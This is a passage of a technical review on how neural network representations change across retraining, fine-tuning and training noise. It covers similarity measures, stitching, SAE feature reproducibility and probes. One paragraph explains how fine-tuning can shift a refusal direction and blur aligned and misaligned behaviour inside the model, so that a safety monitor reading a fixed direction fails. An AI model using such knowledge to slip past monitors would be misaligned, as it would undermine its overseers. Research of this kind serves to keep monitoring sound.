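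*Logic Before Language* (2026) compared the layers within each of several language models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a 0-to-1 score of how similarly two representations arrange the same inputs. The pattern of which layers resembled each other was almost identical across three seeds, with correlations above 0.99. But these scores would be the same even if each run's layers were rotated differently, so they are not evidence that a probe from one run would work on another.

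### Changed data, and the order it comes in

New data changes the gradients, so a feature that used to lower the loss may no longer do so. The order of the data also affects the representation. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* that networks starting from small weights first learn the directions that account for most of the data. A direction that the network discards early is hard to recover because it produces almost no activation and so gets almost no gradient.

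In one experiment, researchers trained 207 small networks to classify bugs described by three yes-or-no features. A rule based on one feature gave the right answer for six of the eight possible bugs, and the other two were exceptions. The training schedules differed in when the exceptions appeared, but each schedule showed every bug equally often overall. When the exceptions came in gradually, 51 per cent of the networks learned both the rule and the exceptions, compared with 41 per cent when the mix stayed constant and 29 per cent when the exceptions came mostly at the start.

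Such effects might fade once networks have trained on the same data for long enough. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) tested this with pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 for ten passes through the data and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order. Mutlu measured the difference between their representations as 1 minus the average CKA at two inner layers.

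A pair counted as matched at the first checkpoint where both networks were at least 97 per cent accurate and within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Of the 20 pairs, 16 matched within 10,000 updates, but their mean difference score at that point was 0.139. Mutlu then trained five pairs for 50,000 shared updates, and the difference persisted.

| Comparison | Pairs | Accuracy gap (points) | Difference score | Predictions that differ |
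| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First matched checkpoint | 16 | at most 0.2 | 0.139 | 3.06% |
| After 10,000 shared updates | 20 | 0.25 | 0.153 | 2.74% |
| After 50,000 shared updates | 5 | 0.18 | 0.190 | 2.93% |
| Rotated digits, first matched checkpoint | 5 | at most 0.2 | 0.162 | 3.17% |

In the rotated version, both tasks contained all ten digits, upright in one and turned by 90 degrees in the other, so the effect does not depend on the two tasks having different labels. In the five long runs, the mean score rose from 0.153 to 0.190, but the score fell for one pair and the rise may be due to chance. After 50,000 updates, the networks in a pair were wrong on about 1.5 and 1.7 per cent of the test images. They disagreed on 2.93 per cent, close to the maximum of 3.2 per cent that those error rates allow, so they mostly got different images wrong.

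The layers still contained the class information after both histories. Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on the frozen layers after 10,000 updates. With 500 examples per digit, the two histories differed in accuracy by 0.09 points on average. With 50 examples per digit, the gap was 0.58 points.

ReLU may be part of the cause. It passes no gradient to a unit while the unit's input is negative, so a unit that stops activating during one task may not recover in the next. LeakyReLU keeps a small slope for negative inputs. Using it lowered the score after 50,000 updates from 0.155 to 0.115. The score fell in all five pairs, which suggests that ReLU contributes, but five pairs are too few to be conclusive.

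These results come from one easy dataset and one small network trained without weight decay, and all except those from the main experiment and the linear classifiers rest on five pairs. No control pair learned the tasks in the same order from different batches. Since Kwok and colleagues found that almost any early difference can make two networks diverge permanently, it is unclear how much of the 0.139 comes from the order of the tasks. The experiment does show that long training on identical data need not make two representations converge again.

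### Noise in continued training

If a network keeps training on the same kind of data after the loss has stopped improving, its weights keep moving, because each step uses a random batch that differs slightly from the data as a whole. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) analyzes this movement in a linear network ŷ = WUx, whose hidden vector is h = Ux. The network learns to reproduce its input, one example at a time, with weight decay of strength γ. Rotating h and undoing the rotation in W changes neither the output nor the weight-decay penalty. The best solutions therefore form a continuous surface in the space of weights, and moving along this surface rotates h.

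A step can push the weights off this surface or along it. Off the surface the loss is higher, so later steps push the weights back, and they hover nearby. Along the surface the loss is constant, so nothing pushes them back and the steps add up to a random walk. For inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution in n dimensions, the direction of a hidden vector diffuses at the rate

D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / (16(1 − γ))

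per step, where η is the learning rate, which scales the size of each step. The mean squared angle after t steps is 2Dt while the angle is small. Doubling the learning rate makes the drift eight times as fast. Without weight decay the drift stops, because the network could then reproduce every example exactly and no example would give a gradient. With η and γ both at 0.1 and n = 3, a typical hidden vector turns by about 10 degrees in 200,000 steps. The vectors turn together, so the distances between them hardly change, but a probe with fixed weights gradually ends up pointing the wrong way.

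Inputs that the network has learned to ignore can also cause drift. Pashakhanloo (2025) showed this for four simple kinds of network in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*. Even at the best solution, an example with both relevant and irrelevant parts causes a small update, and the drift is faster when the irrelevant part has more variance or more dimensions. More varied backgrounds in a stream of training images might therefore make the representation of the objects drift faster, even if the network ignores backgrounds.

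Neuroscientists study the same phenomenon in brains. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines it as a lasting change in how a brain or artificial network represents a task, without a change in performance. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov wanted to explain recordings from a brain region that processes smells, where the activity for a given odour changes over days although the animal still identifies it. Representations of familiar odours drift more slowly there, as do those of frequent inputs in the two-layer model.

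This theory describes a real language model only in part. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, tracked a code model with 1.5 billion parameters through two trillion tokens of training at a constant learning rate. For each of 169 pieces of Python grammar, Wilam recorded the 5 per cent of neurons that responded most. For 16 of the 169, Wilam could test positions where the grammar largely determines the next token, and the loss there settled within the first 4 per cent of training. The sets of neurons kept changing, and by the end only 14 per cent of the neurons from that early point were still in their sets. Removing an early set from the final model did not clearly do more harm than removing random neurons. A linear probe could still read the grammar almost perfectly at each of the three checkpoints where Wilam tried it.

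But frequent constructs did not drift more slowly than rare ones, and drift slowed over training although the learning rate stayed the same, neither of which the two-layer theory predicts. In the one layer that Wilam measured, the weights also moved less far than they would have in a free random walk, and late in training they moved only 30 per cent as far. About 57 per cent of the neurons that left a set later returned to it, while 17 per cent of comparable neurons outside the set entered it. Wilam finds most support for the explanation that noise moves the weights around within a confined region of equivalent solutions, though what confines them is unknown. This was one run of one model, which was still learning other things, so the effects of noise and new learning are hard to separate.

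Some weight changes do not affect the interface. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) found large regions around trained networks where the weights can change while the outputs on a given dataset stay constant. In the second layer of a small ReLU network, at least three quarters of these flat directions change only values that ReLU then sets to zero. Moving along them leaves the hidden values on that dataset unchanged, though it might change them on new inputs.

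### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning combines a steady push from the new objective with the same random noise, and the two act at different speeds. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated them using an artificial grammar in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. Each sentence starts as one symbol, and every symbol expands into two in each round, giving 16 tokens after four rounds. In the main experiment, each symbol had six alternative expansions, which work like synonyms. They trained small transformers on the full grammar, then fine-tuned them on sentences that used only three of the six expansions.

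The share of deleted expansions in the models' output soon fell from a half to nearly zero. But when a deleted synonym replaced a permitted expansion in the input, the hidden vector barely changed, and the model predicted the next token about as well as before. The vectors for the synonyms separated and the predictions got worse only after orders of magnitude more steps.

Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales its updates so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate, η, per step, however large the gradient is. If the updates keep the same sign, a weight moves about ηt in t steps, so covering a distance d takes about d/η steps. If the signs are random, it moves only about η√t, so the same distance takes about (d/η)² steps. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned at three learning rates, the time to suppress the deleted expansions scaled with 1/η, as expected from updates that keep the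 same sign, and the time for the representation to change scaled with 1/η², as expected from updates with random signs.

In a second test, the loss stopped lowering tokens' probabilities once they were low enough. The representation changed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression was not the cause. Weight decay could make the change happen earlier, and a penalty for moving away from the original weights delayed or prevented it.

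The 1/η² is consistent with the η³ in the two-layer theory. In that model, noise moves the weights along the surface only after pushing them off it. Pashakhanloo's later derivation shows that when noise acts directly along the surface, the rate grows with η² instead.

These timescales favour a low learning rate. If developers cut it to a tenth and train ten times as long, the steady push moves the weights just as far, but the noise moves them only about a third as far.

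Luo and colleagues saw the same order of events in a transformer that had learned English and French and then trained on English alone. It stopped writing French long before step 100, and its representation of French deteriorated after that. In two larger code models, this gap between the change in output and the change in representation appeared only in some cases. Their main measure compares two synonymous inputs within the same model, so it could stay constant while all the vectors rotated together. It shows that the model still represents the synonyms similarly, which isn't enough for an old probe to keep working.

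Natural fine-tuning tasks can shift behaviour that they do not target. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four language models on mathematics or programming and measured 15 aspects of alignment, such as refusing harmful requests and agreeing with the user too readily. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers, changed the alignment scores by an average of 5.0 percentage points. Some behaviours shifted early and then partly recovered, but the representations kept moving further from the original ones.

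Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, changed the scores by only 1.5 points. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports a similar contrast inside the networks, where supervised fine-tuning created many new features and erased others, while reinforcement learning left most features in place. The difference may partly come from a penalty on changing the output probabilities, which Elcock and colleagues included in their reinforcement learning. When they added such a penalty to supervised fine-tuning, its strongest setting cut the average change from 4.7 to 2.3 points in a subset of the tests.

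### Which updates move an interface most

These studies use different models and measures, so we have to rank the causes of movement mainly by reasoning about their mechanisms. Training from scratch with a new seed should move an interface most, because nothing ties the new coordinates to the old ones. If the data changes as well, the new representation may lack some of the old information entirely.

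Continued training starts from the old coordinates, and how far the representation moves from them depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Wilam's figures suggest the distance can be large. Over 50,000 to 100,000 steps, the model replaced nearly all of a typical set of neurons early in training and about a third late in training, after subtracting measurement noise. Most fine-tuning is much shorter, so training noise has less time to build up. Supervised fine-tuning with no penalty for change should move the representation more than reinforcement learning or fine-tuning with such a penalty.

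Training runs that start from the same weights can still produce different results. Kwok and colleagues found that fine-tuning is usually far more stable than training from scratch, but on two language tasks the model with the longest pretraining was the most sensitive to small disturbances.

How far the representation moves also depends on which layer the interface is in. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained image networks on one task after another while mixing in stored examples from earlier tasks. Accuracy on the first task stayed high, but its representation drifted further with every new task, and later layers drifted faster than early ones. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found that fine-tuning a reward model, which scores another model's answers, also changed the middle and final layers most. The new objective affects these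 layers most directly because they are closest to the output. Penalising movement can keep them stable, but when Si and Qin did this for the old representation, the network learned new tasks less well.

Elcock and colleagues found that the directions for concepts such as refusal moved most where the behaviour had changed most, and that supervised fine-tuning made aligned and misaligned behaviour harder to tell apart inside the model. An update that barely moves the representation as a whole may therefore seriously affect a safety monitor by moving the one direction it reads.

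## How is the change measured?

To measure how far a representation has moved, researchers run the same n inputs through the old and new networks. They store the latent representations in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per coordinate, and reduce the two matrices to a single number. The simplest measure is the distance ‖X − Y‖, the square root of the sum of squared differences between matching entries. But this distance grows even if the units only swap places, so researchers design most measures to be unaffected by certain changes.

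*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys over thirty similarity measures and lists which changes each one ignores. The right measure depends on which representations should count as the same for the purpose at hand.

### Swapped, rotated and stretched representations

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the two networks arrange the inputs relative to one another. For the linear version, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, subtract each column's mean and then compute

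CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

We can also compute CKA from two n × n tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which hold the inner products between the vectors of every pair of inputs. If we write out each table as one long vector, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two long vectors.

If retraining only rotates the representation, then Y = XQ with QQᵀ = I, so YYᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ and CKA is 1. CKA is also 1 if retraining only reflects the space or reorders the units. Multiplying every coordinate by the same number has no effect because the factor cancels, but stretching one coordinate more than another changes the score.

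Reordering alone is enough to break an old reader. The old two-unit network computed h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y = 2h₁ + h₂. Suppose that retraining only swaps the units, giving

h₁′ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₂′ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y′ = h₁′ + 2h₂′.

For the input (3, 1), the hidden vector changes from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and both networks output 4. Applying the old readout to the new vector gives 2×0 + 2 = 2. Yet CKA between the two hidden layers is exactly 1 for any set of inputs on which the hidden values vary, because an inner product does not depend on the order of the coordinates.

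The Procrustes distance is what remains of the plain distance after the best possible rotation or reflection:

d(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖ over all Q with QᵀQ = I.

A stricter version allows Q only to reorder the units. Uniform scaling affects both versions unless one first scales both matrices to the same norm.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores many more differences between X and Y. It finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs, then a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Nielsen and colleagues used the average of these correlations, called the mean canonical correlation. The weights can absorb any invertible matrix A, so this average is 1 whenever Y = XA.

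The table applies these measures to the hidden vectors for the inputs (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). In the last column, retraining has also multiplied one unit by 3 and the other by 0.5, as in the original example. Identical representations score 1 on the last two measures and have a distance of 0 on the others.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | Units swapped | Units swapped and rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
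| Plain distance | none | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Procrustes, reordering only | reordering | 0 | 4.1 |
| Procrustes | rotation, reflection, reordering | 0 | 4.1 |
| Linear CKA | rotation, reflection, reordering, uniform scaling, shifts | 1 | 0.81 |
| Mean canonical correlation | any invertible linear map, shifts | 1 | 1 |
| *Old readout for (3, 1), where 4 is correct* | | 2 | 1 |

The canonical correlations of 1 would also hold for any larger set of inputs, but with only three inputs they are meaningless, because any two representations with two independent coordinates would score 1. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear map can't distinguish between full-rank representations that have at least as many coordinates as there are inputs. A meaningful canonical correlation for a layer with 4,096 coordinates therefore needs many more than 4,096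 inputs.

A high score on any measure that ignores reordering does not show that a fixed reader still works. Klabunde and colleagues make a similar point about outputs. If one model is certain that every picture shows a cat and another is certain that every picture shows a dog, such a measure would rate their outputs as equivalent. This makes it unsuitable for outputs, because each output has a fixed meaning. The coordinates at an interface also have fixed meanings once the reader's weights are fixed.

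A low score doesn't show that the reader has failed, either. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function while the CKA between them is arbitrarily close to zero. In the small network with an unused third unit, for example, suppose that unit's values are large and unrelated to those of the other two. They then dominate the table of inner products and CKA drops towards zero, but the old readout of the first two units still gives the right answer.

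### What a score implies for probes

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) shows that CKA and CCA measure how closely the best linear readouts of two representations agree, averaged over many possible tasks. Each readout is fitted separately to its own representation, so a high score suggests that probes fitted to the new network would give much the same answers as the old probes gave on the old network.

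CKA can stay high despite a serious loss because it gives more weight to directions with more variance. Suppose a layer has two independent directions, one with 100 times the variance of the other. Deleting the smaller one lowers CKA only to 0.99995, but a monitor that relied on that direction would stop working.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, demonstrated this weakness using BERT, an early language model from Google. They deleted directions from its last layer, starting with those of least variance, and tested how well a linear probe could still tell positive from negative film reviews. They called the change detectable once it exceeded the average difference between BERT models trained from different seeds. With CKA, the change became detectable only after they had deleted 97 per cent of the directions, when the probe's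 accuracy had dropped from 80 to 63 per cent (guessing would give 50). With the Procrustes distance, it became detectable at about 85 per cent, when accuracy was 70 per cent.

A variant of CCA that weights correlations by their importance detected the change earlier, at about 55 per cent. But it was so sensitive to the seed that the seventh layers of two BERT models trained from different seeds looked further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

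CKA is better suited to finding which layers correspond. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different seeds and matched each layer to the most similar layer in another network. The best match was the layer at the same depth 99.3 per cent of the time when they measured similarity with CKA, and 1.4 per cent of the time with mean canonical correlation. So CKA can show where to look in a new network for an old representation, but it is a poor test of whether a particular property is still readable there.

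### Stitching

Stitching tests whether one network's representation can replace another's. Researchers take the upstream part g′ of one trained network and the downstream part h of another, freeze both, and train a small layer s between them, giving the stitched network h(s(g′(x))). The stitching penalty is the stitched network's error minus the error of the network that h came from. It does not measure changes that s can undo or that have no effect on h.

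Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used it to test whether good networks learn similar representations. They trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and joined each pair at one layer after another. For most of the networks, the stitching layer s was a 1 × 1 convolution, which applies the same linear map at every position in the image. The penalty was at most about 3 percentage points. Results were similar when the two networks in a pair were trained on entirely different images.

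They also stitched networks trained on ImageNet without labels to a network trained with labels, and the penalty stayed within about 5 points. In a smaller version of this experiment on CIFAR-10, CKA varied from 0.35 to 0.9 between layers, while the penalty never exceeded 3 points. A classifier trained on 10,000 images even improved when they replaced its early layers, by stitching, with those of a classifier trained on 25,000. As a control, they stitched an untrained network to a trained one and got a high penalty, particularly at later layers, so s was not learning the task by itself.

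Bansal and colleagues concluded that ordinary training produces essentially equivalent representations, but their results all depend on training s, the stitching layer that connects two networks. A fixed interface is a direct connection, and Bansal and colleagues point out that connecting two networks directly would fail even if the networks differed only in the order of their neurons.

Later researchers have questioned how much successful stitching proves. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that late layers of one small network could feed into much earlier layers of another with high accuracy, although layers so far apart should perform different computations. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, ran a basic check on ten ResNet-18 image classifiers and ten small vision transformers. Within a single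 network, a similarity measure should match each layer to itself. Stitching did so only 64 per cent of the time in the ResNets and 24 per cent in the transformers, while CKA, Procrustes and CCA were right every time.

Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to how researchers train s. When accuracy is the only goal, s tends to produce vectors unlike those that h received in its own network, and h happens to classify them correctly. A proof about h that covers only vectors in a set S might then not apply, because many of the stitched network's vectors could fall outside S even if the network keeps its accuracy. They prefer to fit s so that it reproduces h's original input vectors as closely as possible, and to use the remaining distance as the score. This method passed the check within single networks. Between different ResNets, it found the corresponding layer 92.5 per cent of the time, compared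 with 35 per cent for ordinary stitching.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, give a more extreme case. They trained one network to recognise plain patches of ten colours and another to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. They stitched the early layers of the colour network to the later layers of the digit network, training s on colour patches alone. The stitched network classified the colours with 100 per cent accuracy, although its later layers had been trained only on greyscale digits. Random noise in ten clusters also stitched successfully. For a classifier, then, a low penalty may show only that the new vectors fall into separable groups, one for each class.

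*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that such results arise because standard stitching does not account for which input changes each model is insensitive to. It also recommends comparing predictions on individual inputs, since two networks can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes.

### How much change is noise?

Two runs of the same training recipe also produce different representations, so a difference between an old and a new model means little until we know how far apart two reruns are. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured this distance for fine-tuning in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*.

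Each run fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, by training a rank-16 LoRA for 29 steps on 900 examples of function calling, in which a model writes commands for software tools. Only the seed varied between runs. Each model then processed 500 text passages, and sparse autoencoders trained on the original model showed which features were active at layers 14 and 22. Each model's graph links features at layer 14 to the features at layer 22 that were active on the same passages, keeping only the 10,000 strongest links. The distance between two models is the number of links that appear in only one of their graphs, divided by the number that appear in at least one.

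They did the same for supervised fine-tuning of the larger Llama-3.1-8B. They also did it for two other methods of training Qwen3-1.7B: direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

| Model and method | Distance from original model | Distance between reruns | Runs further from the original than any two reruns from each other |
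| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B, supervised | 0.0571–0.0615 | 0.0344–0.0381 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 0.0442–0.0452 | 0.0222–0.0257 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 29 steps | 0.0317–0.0356 | 0.0303–0.0334 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0 of 5 |

Two supervised runs on Qwen3-1.7B were more than half as far from each other as either was from the original model. Someone who compared only one fine-tuned model with the original could easily mistake accidents of that run for effects of fine-tuning. Even so, supervised fine-tuning shifted the graph by an average of 17.8 standard deviations more than the mean distance between reruns.

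Chen and colleagues do not treat the 17.8 as a measure of statistical significance, because they had only four reruns. If fine-tuning did nothing beyond the noise, the original model would be like one more run, so with k reruns, any of the k + 1 models would be equally likely to be the odd one out. The p-value therefore cannot be guaranteed to be below 1/(k + 1), however large the shift. That limit is 1/5 with four reruns, and reaching the conventional 0.05 takes 19. Chen and colleagues later did 20 supervised runs, all outside the noise band, which gives 1/21.

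The results for DPO were borderline, with three of four runs outside the band at 12 steps, one at 29 and three at 60. The effect had seemed to grow with longer training in an earlier analysis, but that pattern disappeared once all the graphs were built on the same type of GPU. Rebuilding a graph on a different type moved it about as far as changing the seed did. GRPO may still have changed something, since all the runs could share a change no larger than the noise. The comparison between methods is limited because the DPO runs used a learning rate ten times lower than the supervised runs, and the full set of tests covers only one small model and one supervised recipe.

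A noise baseline helps to identify why a representation moved, but it can't show that the movement is harmless. A fixed probe gives wrong answers if the direction it reads has moved too far, whether the training objective or the seed moved it. When developers train from scratch, reruns may differ enough to break every probe fitted to the old model, and a new model well within that range of differences would break them too.

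### Do networks converge on the same representation?

Retraining would be less of a problem if all good networks ended up with the same representation. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learned from pictures and another from text. Much of their evidence came from comparing nearest neighbours. For each of about a thousand captioned images, they listed the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to the listed images. The overlap grew with the language model's capability.

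*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that larger models can look more similar purely by chance. On a limited number of inputs, even unrelated representations have a positive CKA. For random vectors with r times as many coordinates as inputs, CKA is about r/(1 + r), which is 0.5 for r = 1 and 0.89 for r = 8, the highest ratio in the paper's data. Researchers also often report the best score among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, which gives them more chances of a high score.

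To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the captions so they no longer match the images, and find the score τ that only 5 per cent of the shuffled sets exceed. They then convert the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for the Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for nearest-neighbour overlap. Chance affects nearest-neighbour overlap much less, because two random lists of ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs overlap by only about 1 per cent.

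They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them. Networks that converged on all distances would also converge on which inputs are close, so this evidence narrows the Platonic hypothesis without refuting it.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the trend in CKA. Gröger and colleagues calibrated the best score over all pairs of layers, and the maximum expected by chance can rise as the model grows. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the models, the calibrated CKA still tended to rise with the language model's size. They consider convergence on distances an open question.

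The evidence from neighbours also depends on how many inputs are tested. *Back into Plato's Cave*, another 2026 study, found that the overlap collapses when researchers use many more inputs but still compare only the ten nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues explain that the ten nearest neighbours in a larger set are closer to the input, so the test depends on finer distinctions. A search system may show only the top ten results from millions of stored vectors, so it depends on agreement at this fine scale, where the evidence for convergence is weakest.

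If a network retrained from scratch agreed with the old one on every distance, as in the ideal Platonic case, their representations could differ only by a rotation, a reflection and a shift, and a single such map would make all the old readers work again. If the networks agreed only on neighbours, a search system that recomputed all its vectors would still find similar documents, at least at a coarse scale, but there might be no rotation that made an old probe work. Neither hypothesis implies that the coordinates stay the same, so under either one an old reader could fail when developers connect it directly to the new network.

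Small experiments give some support to both views. In the digit autoencoders of Moschella and colleagues, distances stayed roughly the same from run to run, as the Platonic hypothesis would suggest. But in the classifiers of Nielsen and colleagues, the distances between classes changed, although most pictures probably still had nearest neighbours of their own class.

Training choices may determine how much two runs agree. Shi and colleagues prove that the training procedure determines whether distances agree between runs of a linear autoencoder, but several of their predictions failed on trained networks that did not meet the theory's assumptions. Most of the evidence in this debate comes from comparing vision models with language models, which is a harder test than comparing two versions of one model.

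## Do human interpretations survive retraining?

Researchers interpret a network by attaching descriptions to its parts. They might find that one neuron activates after a comma, that a direction in some layer represents refusal, or that a group of attention heads determines which name comes next in a sentence. If they repeat the analysis after retraining and get different descriptions, the network may have changed, or the tool may give different results each time they run it, even on the same network. A developer who trains a new SAE on a new model changes both the tool and the network, and can't tell from the result which one caused the difference.

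### How repeatable are the tools?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the network fixed, trained SAEs on the same activations with different seeds, and counted how many features the SAEs shared.

An SAE's features have no fixed order, so counting the features that two SAEs share requires a way to match them. Two features are alike if their encoder weights and decoder columns point in similar directions, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. If each feature instead took its most similar counterpart, several could end up with the same one. For example, features a₁ and a₂ might have cosines of 0.9 and 0.85 with b₁, and 0.8 and 0.1 with b₂. Both are most similar to b₁, but the algorithm pairs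 a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁.

They paired the features twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder columns. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each pairing. That allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, but chance matches are still very unlikely, because two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.035.

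Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Smaller SAEs trained on the small model Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Many unmatched features still looked meaningful. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well which passages would activate it. The closest feature in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to short groups of characters inside words. So a feature can have an accurate label and still be missing from another SAE trained on the same network.

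In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features reappeared. Each SAE had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature whose decoder column had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. Several features could share a match, but one-to-one pairing gave almost the same results. About 52 per cent of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs. About 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

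The stable features carried most of the useful signal. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features activate less often, yet the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions still worsened much less than when they removed stable features. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11 per cent of the descriptions of stable features. The descriptions of stable features more often referred to phrases or grammatical roles.

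Unstable features still reflect some real structure. If the directions for several concepts all lie in one plane, an SAE can describe that plane with many different sets of directions, and training from each seed may produce a different set. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example with 80 features in general positions and 20 in a shared plane. Their SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, too, the subspace that best fitted the unstable features from one seed fitted those from other seeds nearly as well. But the unstable features' effective dimension was about 60 per cent of the layer's, so knowing that a feature lies in this large subspace doesn't narrow down its meaning much.

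Few features were stable in SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of these SAEs' features could still score well, so a high score is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned.

An SAE's settings also affect stability. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds at each of three limits on the number of active features. They called a feature stable if it had a match in both other seeds, again with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The table shows the results after a billion training tokens.

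| Features active at once | Features in regular use | Stable features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

The layer has only 512 coordinates, so a description with 256 active features is hardly sparse. Most of the dictionary also went unused at that setting, but this doesn't explain the collapse in stability, since even among the features in use, only about 16 per cent were stable.

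Lim and colleagues could predict fairly well from a single SAE which features would be stable, with an AUC of 0.87 when 64 features were active. The best single predictor was how close a feature's decoder column was to its ten nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions reappeared more often, the opposite of what the team had expected. To check that the matches were real, they tested whether matched features activated on the same tokens. At the two lower limits on active features, they did, with a median correlation of 0.90.

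Percentages like these depend heavily on the training recipe. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, also studied the third layer of Pythia-70M. They found matches for fewer than 10 per cent of features when comparing decoder columns, and for fewer than 2 per cent under Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule. Their dictionary was twice as large, and the length of training may also differ, which matters because Lim and colleagues found that stability rises steeply with training. When Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the SAE's weights, the match rate under the stricter rule rose to about 35 per cent of the features still in use, but the penalty also disabled around 90 per cent of the dictionary.

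Tools for finding circuits have a similar weakness. A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to perform a given task, and researchers find it by running the network on a set of examples. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, point out that adding or replacing a few equivalent examples can change the circuit even though the network is the same. Their remedy is to delete each example with probability p, search again, and repeat this many times. They keep a component only if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs. With high statistical confidence, the decision to keep it would then survive any r changes to the example set, where

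r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. The guarantee covers changes to the examples, not to the network, so it removes one source of doubt when comparing an old model with a new one.

Researchers can compare the two models fairly by applying the same frozen SAE to both, or by training several SAEs on each and looking for differences between the models that are larger than the differences between seeds.

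### Neurons in other runs and later checkpoints

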